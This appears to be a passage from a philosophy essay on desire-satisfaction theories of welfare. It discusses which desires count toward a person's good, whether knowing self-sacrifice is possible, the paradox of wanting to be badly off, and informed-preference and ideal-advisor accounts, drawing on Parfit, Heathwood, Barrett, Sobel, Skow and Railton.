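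A knowledge requirement still gives the wrong answer about the exile. He can't find out how his children are doing, so under this requirement his desire to be a successful parent contributes nothing to his welfare, whether or not he has succeeded.

### Accepting that the cure is a benefit

Lukas concludes that the drawbacks of the boundaries outweigh their benefits, and that the recovery really is good for Parfit. His own theory is unrestricted and Summative. He points out that, on this theory, the combination of Parfit's wanting the recovery and its happening is what is good for Parfit. This combination has to do with Parfit even if the recovery alone does not.

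Kagan argues against any benefit of this kind. He reasons that increasing someone's welfare benefits the person, and a person is just a body and a mind, so every change in welfare must involve a change in the person's body or mind. Lukas answers that we should distinguish a person from his life. Lukas was in St. Louis when he wrote the paper, which was a fact about his life but not an intrinsic property of his body or mind. An exact duplicate of him, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would have the same body and mind but could not teach students or have a family. What a person wanted, and whether it came about, can likewise be facts about his life.

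This is a good answer to Kagan, and anyone who thinks the undiscovered affair harms the husband probably needs something like it. But it shows only that the stranger's recovery could matter to Parfit's welfare, and Lukas still has to explain why it seems not to.

Lukas thinks that we mistake a tiny benefit for no benefit. On his account, a person has perhaps millions of desires over a lifetime, most of them about the person's own body, work, family and friends, and a mild wish about a stranger is only one of them. If Parfit's other desires contribute 2,000,000 to his total and the stranger's recovery contributes 2, the recovery adds one part in a million.

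Small size doesn't seem to be the right explanation, though. One of Lukas's examples of an everyday desire is wanting an itch on his ear to stop. Relieving one itch also makes almost no difference to a whole life, but it is easy to see that it is good for the person with the itch.

Lukas also assumes that the wish is fairly mild, whereas Parfit described a strong one, and even mild wishes can add up. Suppose a woman prays every night for a hundred hospital patients she has never met, a different hundred each time, and her wish for each patient's recovery has strength 2. Over twenty years she has 730,000 such wishes, which add 1.46 million to her total if all the patients recover and subtract as much if none do. If the rest of her life contributes 2 million, her total could be anywhere from 0.54 million to 3.46 million, depending on how many patients recover, which she never learns. Lukas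 could consistently accept this result, because she evidently cares about these patients more than about almost anything else, but the benefit would no longer be so small that we might have overlooked it.

### Wanting something for one's own sake

Barrett's paper, which the philosophy journal *Ergo* published in 2025, proposes a boundary that doesn't depend on what the desire is about. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for, and how strong it is. Barrett adds the person for whose sake one has it, which he calls the desire's target. A desire then has the form

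D(A, *x*, *s*, *t*),

meaning that A wants *x* with strength *s* for the sake of *t*. A daughter who is up for an award might accuse her father of wanting her to win for his sake and not for hers. Her complaint makes sense even though he has the desire, its object is her winning, and it may be equally strong in either case.

The difference might be that the selfish father wants the award only as a means to his own pride. Barrett replies that people can also have different targets when they want something for itself. If a friend's child is in danger, you might want the child to be safe for the child's sake or for your friend's, and in either case not as a means to anything else.

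His solution to the scope problem is that something is good for a person to the extent that the person wants it for his or her own sake. If the father wants his daughter to win with strength 3 for his own sake and 7 for hers, her winning the award adds 3 to his welfare. Parfit presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery adds nothing to Parfit's welfare. Parents can benefit when their children do well, because in close relationships people come to want this for their own sake too. In one of Barrett's examples, a parent asks a child who doesn't care about safety to wear a helmet "for me".

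An anonymous referee objected that Parfit might want the stranger to recover for Parfit's own sake. Barrett replies that if Parfit felt he had met a kindred spirit, the recovery plausibly benefits him, as it would if the stranger were a close friend. Without some such reason, the wish is as bizarre as wanting to have exactly 92 friends, and whether pointless desires count is a different problem.

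A more serious worry is that the proposal is circular. Perhaps wanting something for your own sake just means wanting it because it would be good for you. If so, we can't use such wants to explain what is good for you. Barrett responds with the example of a parent whose adult son benefits greatly from a life of debauchery and villainy. The parent wants him to become a good person, for his sake, while admitting that this would lower his welfare. If the parent's desire makes sense, wanting something for someone's sake is not the same as wanting it because it would increase their welfare.

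The example seems to rebut the charge of circularity, but a practical problem remains: an index would require us to find out the target of each desire as well as its strength, and people may not be able to tell us. A father who wonders how much he wants his daughter's award for his own sake may have no better way to tell than to ask himself how good it would be for him.

### The four cases together

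The table shows what each boundary implies about the stranger, the exile whose own mistakes ruined his children's lives, the fan who learns that her team has won, and the husband who never discovers the affair. The first row gives the verdicts most people probably find intuitive.

| | Stranger recovers | Exile failed as a parent | Team wins | Undiscovered affair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive verdict | No benefit | Bad for him | Good for her | Bad for him |
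| Every desire counts | Good for Parfit | Bad for him | Good for her | Bad for him |
| Only desires about one's own life | No benefit | Bad for him | No benefit | Bad for him |
| Only outcomes that require the person to exist | No benefit | Depends on the exact wish | No benefit from the win itself | Bad for him |
| Only outcomes the person knows about | No benefit | No difference | Good for her | He misses a benefit |
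| Only outcomes the person believes in | No benefit | No difference | Good for her | No difference |
| Only what one wants for one's own sake | No benefit | Bad for him | Good for her | Bad for him |

Overvold's test counts the affair because the wife can be faithful to her husband only while he exists. It also counts the exile's desire if he wanted to be a successful parent, since he can't be one now without existing now. It doesn't count his desire if he wanted his children to flourish because of their upbringing, which could still happen after he is dead.

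Only Barrett's proposal gives the intuitive verdict in every case, and it does so only if each person wants the thing for the sake of the person we would expect. This is easy to believe about the husband but less clear for the fan, who might want the win for the players' sake, or for nobody's in particular, as people may want there to be beauty in the world. If so, the win itself does her no good on Barrett's theory, even though she cares about it as much as any other fan.

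### Wishes fulfilled after death

Suppose the exile's children do well until he dies, and his mistakes ruin their lives only afterward. Parfit thinks the Success Theory should still count this as making the exile's life worse. If asked, the exile would have said he wanted it to be true, even after his death, that he had been a successful parent. Parfit argues that if the exile's ignorance made no difference while he was alive, his death can't make a difference either, because it only ensures that he will never know.

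Lukas borrows an example from Joel Feinberg that supports the same conclusion. Judy devotes thirty years to an institution she founded, partly for the good it does and partly for her own glory. A month before she dies, it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide this from her. If the collapse made her life worse, it is hard to see why the same collapse a month after her death would not have done so.

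Overvold's test implies that it would have made no difference, because whatever happens to the institution after Judy's death can happen without her. This has some plausibility, since a living person who knows nothing of a disaster at least exists when it happens, so it can be bad for them. Dorsey's way of dating benefits offers a reply, because the harm could belong to the years when Judy was alive and wanted the institution to last.

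Some wishes of the dead are not about their own lives. Griffin mentions that Leonardo da Vinci wanted humans to fly, and that the Wright brothers fulfilled this wish centuries later. Their flight benefited Leonardo according to an unrestricted theory, but not according to the Success Theory, unless he wanted his own work to lead to it. The Success Theory's verdict is less clear for the woman who wanted to be buried in her village churchyard, because her burial involves her body but is arguably not part of her life.

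On Heathwood's 2006 theory, the burial itself doesn't benefit her, though she benefited while alive from believing that her family would carry out her wishes. Barrett is inclined to think that fulfilling such wishes doesn't benefit the dead, but his proposal is compatible with either answer.

If wishes like these count, nobody can be sure of a person's final welfare score when that person dies. Leonardo da Vinci died in 1519, but his wish for a working flying machine was not fulfilled until the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

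## The knowing sacrifice: choosing what is worse for oneself

Overvold wanted to exclude some desires because he thought a theory of welfare that counts them all makes it impossible to knowingly sacrifice one's own interests.

Suppose Miriam is a forty-year-old architect whose older brother, Sam, brought her up after their parents died. Sam has a severe stroke, and his doctors expect him to live for about twenty years. Miriam can close her practice and look after him at home, or keep working and find him a decent nursing home. She once nursed an aunt for a year, so she knows what the work is like. She also knows that if she kept the practice, she would feel guilty for several years, then get over it and have a good life. She closes the practice. Most people would say she has given up the life that would have been better for her.

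### Why the theory seems to rule this out

Overvold's argument has four premises:

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, the person knows what it will cost her, and some alternative would have been better for her.
2. If the act is voluntary, it is what she most wants to do, all things considered.
3. If she is also fully informed, it is what she most wants to do when informed.
4. According to the theory, what a person most wants to do when informed is best for her.

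It follows that no alternative would have been better for Miriam, so she has sacrificed nothing. The argument doesn't depend on any details about her, so the same would be true of everyone. Overvold's own example is a man who kills himself and makes it look like an accident so that his life insurance will pay for his four sons to go to college.

Overvold admits that people usually reserve the word "self-sacrifice" for very large losses, while his first premise doesn't require the loss to be that large. But if nobody can knowingly accept a small net loss, nobody can knowingly accept a large one either.

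The second premise is easier to question, because Miriam may have acted from duty rather than desire. Overvold replies that he uses "want" for anything that motivates a person, including a sense of duty. This protects the second premise but makes the fourth harder to believe, because if every motive counts as wanting, there is less reason to think that people always benefit from getting what they want. Heathwood's restriction to genuine attraction is one way to reject the fourth premise.

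The theory doesn't imply that Miriam's motives are selfish, though critics often say that it turns everyone into an egoist. Sobel (1998) explains in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* that such a theory makes a person's benefit depend on her concern. Miriam may be thinking only of Sam, and the theory implies that looking after him is best for her because she cares about it so much.

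### Sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about economics a few years earlier. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment (described in Peter and Schmid, 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). A person acts from sympathy when someone else's good or bad fortune affects her own welfare. She acts from commitment when she does something for another reason, such as believing it is right, accepting that it may be worse for her.

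Miriam could have acted from sympathy or commitment. If the thought of Sam in a nursing home would have made her miserable for twenty years, looking after him might have been better for her too. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, thinks we shouldn't call this a literal sacrifice, though Miriam could still be proud of it. But as we described her, Miriam would have got over her guilt. She looks after Sam out of commitment, because she thinks she owes it to him.

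She ranks looking after Sam first whichever motive she has, so we can't tell from the ranking whether she is making a sacrifice. The same is true of Ana's night at her father's bedside. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen objects that economists expect one ranking to show a person's interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. He says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

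One can describe commitment as acting against one's preferences, as *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) does, which denies Overvold's second premise. One can also describe it as acting on a preference that isn't for one's own good, which denies his fourth. Either description would allow for Miriam's sacrifice.

The two motives are harder to separate than Sen's definitions suggest. Sobel points out that being pained by someone else's pain is often already a moral response. Miriam's distress about Sam may come partly from her belief that she owes him better. If so, the same feeling both lowers her welfare and gives her a reason to accept other losses.

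### Counting the desires within each life

Heathwood grants that Miriam does what she most wants, and he doesn't exclude any of her desires. But he denies that the life she prefers when she chooses must be the best one for her, because his Summative theory adds up the desires she would have at every point in each life.

Here is how it might work for Miriam over the twenty years, with invented strengths:

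| What Miriam wants | She looks after Sam | She keeps her practice |
|---|---|---|
| At forty, to choose the life with Sam | +10 | −10 |
| Each year, to look after Sam herself | 20 years at +8 = +160 | 5 years at −8, then 15 at −2 = −70 |
| Each year, to design buildings | 20 years at −5 = −100 | 20 years at +8 = +160 |
| Each year, to have rest, friends and travel | 20 years at −2 = −40 | 20 years at +5 = +100 |
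| Total | +30 | +180 |

Her preference between the two lives appears in the first row, where it counts as only one desire among many and carries no more weight than an equally strong desire she has at fifty-five. Keeping the practice would have been 150 points better for her, but she prefers to look after Sam even though she knows all of this. If that is right, the fourth premise is false of Summative theories, even those that count every desire.

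Heathwood argues that she could prefer the life with the lower total even if she knows vividly that the architect's life would satisfy far more of her desires. A person can know what she will want later without being moved by it now, as happens when people avoid the dentist. This does not require weakness of will. He imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two options. In the first, she lives in decadence and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the second, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer cares that they do. She can see that the first would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because she cares about other people *now*.

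Heathwood has another reason to add up satisfied and frustrated desires over a whole life. Miriam's preference between the two lives might reverse at fifty, and a theory that goes by her current preference would then have to say that the same life was better for her at forty but not at fifty. The lifetime total doesn't depend on when she compares the lives.

However, a Global theory can't use this reply. It measures Miriam's welfare by her informed preference about her life as a whole, which is to look after Sam, so it still implies that she gives nothing up. This is awkward for anyone who adopted a Global theory because of Parfit's addict, since the theory's implications are intuitive in his case but not in Miriam's. Heathwood can handle both cases by adding up only genuine attractions. A Global theorist could instead ask which life Miriam prefers for her own sake, which would presumably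 be the architect's. But this raises the same worry about circularity as Barrett's proposal.

### When Sam is all she cares about

In the table, Miriam still wants what she gave up. But people who devote themselves to a cause often stop wanting much else. Suppose that soon after closing the practice, she loses all interest in buildings, travel and free time. The frustrations of −100 and −40 disappear, so her total rises from 30 to 170.

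That is still less than 180, because Heathwood measures the architect's life by the desires she would have had in it. His example is Alice, who badly wants to go dancing on a Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She stays all evening, so presumably she wants to be there more than at the disco, but it doesn't follow that she is having the better night. At the disco she would have wanted to hear the next song and keep dancing with her partner, and those desires would have been satisfied.

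To show that the theory leaves no room for sacrifice here, a critic has to assume that Miriam would have been just as preoccupied with Sam if she had kept her practice. Her unfulfilled wish to look after him would then have counted for −8 in each of the twenty years, and she would have cared about her buildings and her free time at only +2 each per year. Her total as an architect would have been −10 − 160 + 40 + 40 = −90, compared with 170 for looking after him. On that assumption, the theory implies that closing the practice was much better for her than keeping it.

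Heathwood accepts the equivalent conclusion about Alice. If she would have spent her time at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he no longer finds it intuitive that she is doing what is worse for her. She can deserve praise without having made a sacrifice. This is easy to accept about one evening but harder to accept about the twenty years in which Miriam loses her profession and most of her friends. Still, she would have been wretched at her drawing board too, and it is unclear what she would have gained by staying there.

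Heathwood's theory still has the difficulty that Miriam's sacrifice becomes smaller the more completely she devotes herself to Sam. Barrett's proposal avoids this. If Miriam wants to look after Sam entirely for his sake, her wishes about him don't count toward her own welfare, so looking after him counts for 0 and keeping the practice for 80. She would then be making a sacrifice, though a modest one, since she wanted little else.

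### Dividing the care

Utilitarians want to promote everyone's total welfare. Sobel argues that a measure that includes everything a person prefers is morally the wrong thing to promote.

Suppose that living at home with Miriam adds 200 to Sam's welfare and subtracts 150 from hers. A utilitarian would say that she ought to look after him even though it is worse for her. But if whatever she prefers on the whole is best for her, she can't follow this advice as the utilitarian means it, because once concern for total welfare leads her to prefer looking after Sam, doing so becomes best for her too. Her moral concern is already counted in the measure of her own interests, so it can't give her a reason to act against them. Sobel notes that Arrow, quoting the economist Abram Bergson, assigned the task of promoting the total to an imagined official whose only aim in life is to carry out other people's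 values. On this preference-based measure, an ordinary citizen who shared that aim could not knowingly lose by acting on it.

This objection doesn't apply to Heathwood's theory, on which Miriam can prefer what is worse for her. Sobel's other objection is harder to avoid. He borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which Desdemona and Iago have to divide a cake. Iago wants all of it, and Desdemona wants to split it evenly because that would be fair. If we treat their first choices as equal claims and choose the midpoint, Iago gets three-quarters of the cake.

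Suppose that Miriam shares the care of Sam with their younger brother, Adam. Sam needs forty hours a week. Miriam thinks they should do twenty hours each, and Adam wants her to do all forty. If they compromise halfway between their preferences, she does thirty. If she believes morality requires such compromises, she will now prefer to do thirty. The next compromise is then thirty-five, followed by thirty-seven and a half, and so on toward forty. The process ends only when she most wants Adam to do nothing. Arrow conceded in reply to Gibbard that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but he found it hard to state a coherent position.

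Heathwood's way of counting has a similar result. Suppose Adam has a practice of his own and cares about work and free time exactly as Miriam does, but has no wish to look after Sam. Closing his practice would take him from +260 to −140, a loss of 400, while Miriam would lose only 150 by closing hers. Someone trying to maximize total welfare would give Miriam the job because she cares about doing it. She would mind losing her buildings as much as Adam would, which weakens the defense that people often give a task to whoever minds it least. Her devotion to Sam offsets part of that loss in the sum, so maximizing the sum means asking more of her.

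Desdemona could complain that she misunderstood the question. She took it to be about which division she would choose as the sole judge, when it was really about which of her wishes should enter someone else's calculation. Sobel points out that "I would like us to see this film" could be a view about what the whole group should do or just one vote. Under the autonomy principle he proposes, each person, when informed, decides which of her concerns should get the weight she is due, knowing how they will be combined with other people's. Miriam could then put forward her wishes for work and rest, and leave fairness to the procedure.

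Sobel doesn't offer this as a definition of welfare, since reaching a goal that Miriam would never ask anyone to help with could still make her life better. He also thinks it would be odd for morality to promote, on her behalf, a narrower measure that does track her own good. He imagines a waiter who takes an order for salad, asks what the customer would want if health didn't matter, and brings ice cream. Miriam might likewise object if people who wanted to help her insisted on reopening her practice instead of helping with Sam. Her objection to how they helped seems fair, but it doesn't count against the narrower measure as an account of her welfare, because she can object in this way only if she cares about something more than her own good.

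### Wanting to be badly off

Miriam accepts a worse life for Sam's sake, but someone might, more strangely, want a bad life for its own sake. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) describes a person who feels so guilty about past crimes that he wants to be badly off, and takes an arduous, boring and insignificant job. If his daily frustrations come to −60 and his wish to be badly off has strength 10, satisfying the wish brings his total to −50. He is still badly off, as he wanted, so his case is not a problem for the theory.

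The wish to be badly off leads to a contradiction when a person's other desires nearly balance. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, supposes that these other desires contribute −6 to the person's welfare. If the wish to be badly off is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4, so he isn't badly off and the wish is not satisfied. If the wish is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16, so he is badly off and the wish is satisfied after all.

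More generally, if the other desires come to *F* and the wish has strength *s*, a contradiction arises whenever

−*s* ≤ *F* < *s*.

Someone whose only desire is to be badly off has *F* = 0, so the contradiction arises however weak that desire is. On a Global theory, it arises even without numbers, because if a person prefers whichever of two lives is worse for him, his preference makes that life better for him.

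Heathwood replies that these are "everyone's paradoxes". If a person's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, that desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't, whatever welfare is. Heathwood expects that whatever solves this paradox will also solve the one about welfare. One possible solution is that nobody can have such a desire, even if it seems to them that they do.

Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, objects that wanting one's life to go badly seems coherent. It becomes impossible only if we assume that welfare is the satisfaction of desire, and someone who thinks that welfare is simply pleasure has no difficulty with it. Skow adds a case in which one person wants only that a second be well off, and the second wants only that the first be badly off. The desire-satisfaction theory implies a contradiction here too, but it is hard to believe that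 two people couldn't feel this way about each other.

Denying that someone can want to be badly off also has odd results for a single person. Skow imagines a man who wants to be badly off at strength 10 but can't resist a bowl of peanuts, which he wants at strength 20. His welfare is 10, and there is no contradiction. As he eats, his craving weakens. Once it falls below 10, he would have to stop wanting to be badly off, although as far as he can tell only his craving for peanuts has changed.

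Another way out is to let people have the wish but not count it toward welfare. Bradley considers three grounds for this:

- **The wish is unworthy.** But a wrongdoer who wants to suffer out of a sense of justice may be more admirable for it.
- **It is a desire about one's own desires.** But a smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes seems better off when the craving goes.
- **It is about a whole life.** But the contradiction can arise without any such desire. Suppose someone lives for two days. On Tuesday he wants only that Wednesday not go well, and on Wednesday he wants only that Tuesday went well. If Tuesday's desire is satisfied, Tuesday went well, so Wednesday's desire is satisfied too. But then Wednesday goes well, and Tuesday's desire is frustrated. Starting from the assumption that it is frustrated leads back the other way.

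Hare's rule would exclude both desires in the two-day case, because each is about another day, but it wouldn't exclude a wish to be badly off right now, which causes the problem in Skow's example.

Skow's own solution lets desires be satisfied to a degree, from −1 for completely frustrated to 1 for completely satisfied. Suppose that welfare at any moment can range from −100 to 100, and that the wish to be badly off is satisfied to degree −*W*/100 when welfare is *W*. Then

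*W* = −6 + 10 × (−*W*/100),

which gives *W* ≈ −5.5. The person is badly off, and his wish is satisfied to a degree of about 0.05, which makes him very slightly better off than he would be without it. If the wish is his only desire, his welfare is exactly 0. The solution doesn't depend on the straight line or on the limits of 100. It requires only that the degree of satisfaction change continuously with welfare, with no sudden jumps.

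This still rules out one kind of desire, a wish to be badly off that any negative level of welfare would satisfy completely and any other level would not satisfy at all. Skow doubts that people can tell by reflection that they have a desire with such a sharp cut-off. He also suspects that a runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes a minute longer has her desire satisfied to some degree. But he has no general account, which his view needs, of how slow she would have to be before her time counted against her welfare.

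## The allergic diner and the untrained palate: informed preferences

Miriam knew what she would lose by closing her practice. But people often harm themselves because they don't know something. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of the cherry pie in front of him, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie would satisfy a strong desire but would plainly not be in his interests.

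Counting only intrinsic preferences excludes some preferences that rest on mistakes. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe Ahmed, who prefers to leave the house at six because he wrongly believes he would otherwise miss the seven o'clock train. He wants to leave at six only to catch the train, so his preference doesn't count. The diner, however, wants the pie for its own sake, so that preference still counts.

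The standard remedy is to count informed preferences, the ones a person would have if fully and vividly aware of the relevant non-evaluative facts. If the diner knew what the pie would do to him, he would probably stop wanting it. But philosophers have described this informed state in several ways, which don't always yield the same preferences.

### Foresight, plans and exposure

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, considers only what a man desires for himself, which sets aside concerns like Miriam's for her brother. He notices that people can know the facts and still choose badly. A man may drink champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or take revenge when he knows he would do better to make peace. According to Sidgwick, the man foresees the bad effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so they do little to weaken his desire. Sidgwick therefore requires the forecast of effects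 to be "emotional as well as intellectual".

It also has to cover more than the option the man takes. Some ways of living change what people want, so they never regret a choice that left them worse off. Sidgwick's example is someone who could have been something better but lives "the life of a contented pig" until he dies. Sidgwick therefore asks what a person would desire now if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to him.

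Parfit's method for the party and *King Lear* compares the preferences the man would have after each choice, whereas Sidgwick's formula uses only his present desires. The formula works well for a young man deciding whether to become a contented pig. If we ask him again at fifty, after he has become one, he will judge all his options by the desires this way of life has given him.

John Rawls adapted the idea to whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the passage that Heathwood quotes, a person's good depends on the plan he would choose after careful reflection. Knowing all the relevant facts, he would review what it would be like to carry out each plan and find the one that best realized his more fundamental desires. The diner's desire for pie matters only to the extent that pie fits into the best plan. The plan may include desires he doesn't have yet, since someone who chooses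 a career is partly choosing what to want later.

In Richard Brandt's test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this process.

Whether a desire survives depends on the person's psychology, so the test can give odd results. A man's childhood fear of dogs might last through a thousand vivid reminders that his neighbor's spaniel is harmless, and his wish to avoid the spaniel would then pass. A harmless desire could also fail. A man with no allergy might never want cherry pie again after spending a month vividly picturing what his stomach does to it.

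### Why facts about value don't count

The diner's information can include the allergy, the taste of the pie, how it feels to be ill, and what he will miss while he recovers. It can't include the claim that pie isn't worth being ill for, or that one kind of life is better for him than another.

Parfit notes that a defender of an objective list could say that the most relevant facts are those about what is good and bad for people, and that anyone who knew them would want the good things. The objective-list theory and the preference theory would then agree about every life but give opposite explanations. On the first, people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, while on the second, deception is bad for them because they want not to be deceived. Greaves and Lederman exclude any condition that depends on prior claims about what is objectively better for the person, because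 some other theory of welfare would then largely determine what counts as good for that person.

This restriction makes it harder to explain why information should matter. If wanting something makes it good, it is not obvious why an ignorant desire should fail to do so. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's work, quotes a distinction between responses that *track* an independent fact and responses that *constitute* it. Keeping a thermometer out of the sun makes it more accurate because the air has a temperature regardless of what the thermometer reads. A preference theorist can't say that information makes desires more accurate in the same way, because on this theory there is no independent fact for them to track.

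A better answer is that the diner's preference is defective by his own standards, as Greaves and Lederman say of preferences based on misinformation. He wants not to be ill, and he would object if someone who knew about the allergy served him the pie. This explains why information matters when a mistake frustrates something else a person already wants, but not why we should count desires the person would acquire only by becoming better informed.

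### Good in itself and bad overall

Heathwood doesn't think the pie requires any change to the theory. When we say that eating the pie is not in the diner's interests, we mean that it is bad for him once we include its effects. A theory that counts his actual desires has the same implication, because the illness will frustrate many of them. With invented strengths:

| What the diner wants | He eats the pie | He leaves it |
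|---|---|---|
| To eat the pie | +6 | −6 |
| Not to feel sick tonight | −15 | +15 |
| To go on a hike tomorrow | −5 | +5 |
| Total | −14 | +14 |

The theory does imply that eating the pie is good *in itself* for the diner. Heathwood finds this intuitive, since the diner very much wants the pie and we are ignoring what happens next. Heathwood's reply also doesn't depend on whether knowing about the allergy would end the diner's desire. Some people would still long for the pie, and eating it would still be bad for them overall.

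The reply works even if the allergy kills the diner painlessly in his sleep. He would have no later desires that the pie could frustrate, but the total for his life would be far lower than if he had left the pie and lived another forty years.

Defenders of a Global theory can't use this reply as easily. Suppose a man wants above all to spend his life looking for a lost city that never existed. His daily frustration at not finding it counts against the search if we add up his desires, but nothing does if we count only his preference about his life as a whole and he never learns the truth. Parfit's version of the Global theory therefore appeals to what a person would prefer if he knew the relevant facts.

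### Caviar for someone who doesn't like it

James Griffin accepted that he would change much of what he wanted if he fully appreciated everything he could have. But in a passage that Heathwood quotes, he points out that he might not be glad to get the things he would then want unless he had first learned to appreciate them. An acquired taste is the clearest example: "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", he writes, because he would need to train his palate first.

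Suppose a fully informed Griffin would want caviar at strength 8, while the actual Griffin finds it salty and unpleasant. If informed desires determine his welfare, every spoonful benefits the actual Griffin considerably. Heathwood objects that caviar may benefit the informed Griffin this much, but a theory of welfare should also apply to people unlike him. The informed-desire theory also seems to abandon the idea that a person's good must have some appeal for that person, which was a main reason for accepting a desire theory.

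The simple version can also miss things that are good for people. A hiker lost in fog would benefit from a map. But if she were fully informed she wouldn't want one, because she would already know the way.

### Railton's advisor

Peter Railton changed the question we put to the informed person. *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of a collection of his essays, quotes the procedure. We imagine giving an actual person, A, full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, so that he becomes A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, rather than what A+ now wants for himself.

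This ideal advisor handles both cases well. Griffin's advisor may love caviar but tell the actual Griffin to have toast, or perhaps to start with something milder and work up to caviar. The hiker's advisor doesn't need a map but would want the hiker to have one.

The informed-preference account also doesn't rely on facts about value. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, remarks that secular intellectuals were so used to treating morality as subjective or conventional that most had difficulty imagining what moral facts could be. Facts about what someone would want are less mysterious, although they may be very hard to discover.

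The wording of the account affects what counts as good for a person. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang words it this way: something is good for A if his idealized self wants A to *desire* it. Suppose that A lies awake because he wants so badly to sleep. His idealized self would want him to sleep, but would also want him to stop wanting to, so sleep would not count as good for him on Zhuang's wording. Heathwood's wording avoids this problem because it defines A's good by what his idealized self would want him to *get*.

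### An advisor who despises you

Heathwood also objects that the advisor may not wish the actual person well. Griffin's advisor might find Griffin's ignorance and poor taste pathetic. He might think that if he were ever that uncultivated again, he would want to be shot, or at least made to eat the caviar. But the advisor's contempt wouldn't make being shot good for Griffin.

We could require the advisor to be benevolent. Richard Arneson writes, "The ideal advisor's sole aim is to advance the well-being of the advisee" (quoted in Heathwood). But this seems viciously circular. It defines what is good for Griffin as whatever an advisor who wants what is good for Griffin would want for him. To apply the definition, the advisor would already need to know what Griffin's welfare consists in, which the account was supposed to explain.

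If Barrett is right about the parent of the debauched son, people can want things for someone's sake that would lower that person's welfare. An advisor who is benevolent in this sense could want such things for Griffin, so asking what the advisor would want for Griffin's sake might not tell us what would be good for Griffin.

Another option is to tell the advisor that he is about to become the actual Griffin again. He would then have a personal stake in what happens to Griffin, and we wouldn't need to mention benevolence. But this wouldn't get rid of the contempt, because the wish to be shot was a wish about what should happen to *himself* if he became so ignorant again.

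Excluding contempt, spite and similar attitudes by name might be enough. This avoids the circularity if we can describe these attitudes without using the idea of welfare. But spite seems to be a desire that someone do badly, so describing it may require that idea.

### Living as a nun and as a singer

Even an advisor with no ill will has to compare the lives open to a person, which can be very different. Suppose Clare, who is twenty, could enter a convent and live there in near silence, or tour the world as a jazz singer. Her advisor needs to know what each life would be like. A written description isn't enough, just as you can't learn how caviar tastes by reading about it. It seems that the advisor would have to live both lives, at least in imagination.

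Suppose the advisor tours as a singer for forty years and then enters the convent. The silence might be a relief after the crowds, or she might miss the applause. Neither would be true of a woman who had entered at twenty and never sung in public. The advisor needed to know what the convent is like for that woman, but she has learned what it is like for a retired singer. Reversing the order creates the same problem, because she would then experience touring as a former nun.

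A defender could suppose that the advisor lives as a nun with no memory of the stage, then as a singer with no memory of the convent, and recovers both sets of memories at the end. But she then has to react to those memories with some set of values. If she has the nun's values, she may find the touring vain, and if she has the singer's, she may find the convent a waste. If she mixes the two, her preference is that of a third woman, and it is unclear why it should determine what is good for Clare.

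Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he argues that the limitations we remove from the informed person play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. The nun may love the hour when sunlight reaches the cloister partly because so little else happens to her. Someone who remembered a thousand other lives might not be able to care about it in the same way.

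Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that any one person could have all the traits needed to appreciate every life she might lead. Clare would become a different sort of person in each life, and what she can appreciate depends on what sort of person she is. This challenges the common thought that we could evaluate our options if only we had enough information about all of them at once. Rosati also cites Allan Gibbard's defense of the view that the problem of comparing utilities between people also arises within a single life. If Gibbard is right, comparing the nun with the singer may be about as hard as comparing Ana with Ruth.

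Rosati also objects, in Norlin's (1995) summary, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *A+* may have changed so much that his opinion no longer has any authority for A. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire theories to a similar intuition, that the goals we use to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to the person's own.

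### Ways to answer Sobel and Rosati

The advisor can probably still make many comparisons. She can tell that Clare would be better off in a convent with a sound roof than in the same convent with a leaking one, and she can rank most recording contracts. The account would then give a ranking with gaps, as Binder's rule did for Helen. But a gap between the convent and the stage is serious, because Clare has to choose between them.

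One could also argue that the objection sets too high a standard. A woman who has recovered from depression can be sure that she is better off now, although she can no longer feel how everything looked to her when she was ill. This seems right and suggests that people can compare lives without experiencing both from a single standpoint. But the comparison may be easy for her only because she also wanted to be well while she was depressed, whereas the nun and the singer might each be glad not to be the other.

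We could fix the standpoint by keeping Clare's present values. Greaves and Lederman note that theorists disagree about whether becoming informed may change a person's fundamental values. If it may not, the advisor only has to work out which life best fits what Clare cares about at twenty. But in Pettigrew's terms, this gives all the weight to her present self. If she now cares mostly about adventure, the advisor will recommend against the convent, however much she would have come to love it.

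Requiring only more information, rather than full information, does not guarantee better choices, because a person can learn more and choose worse. If the allergic diner hears that the cherries come from a famous orchard, he is better informed than before and wants the pie even more.

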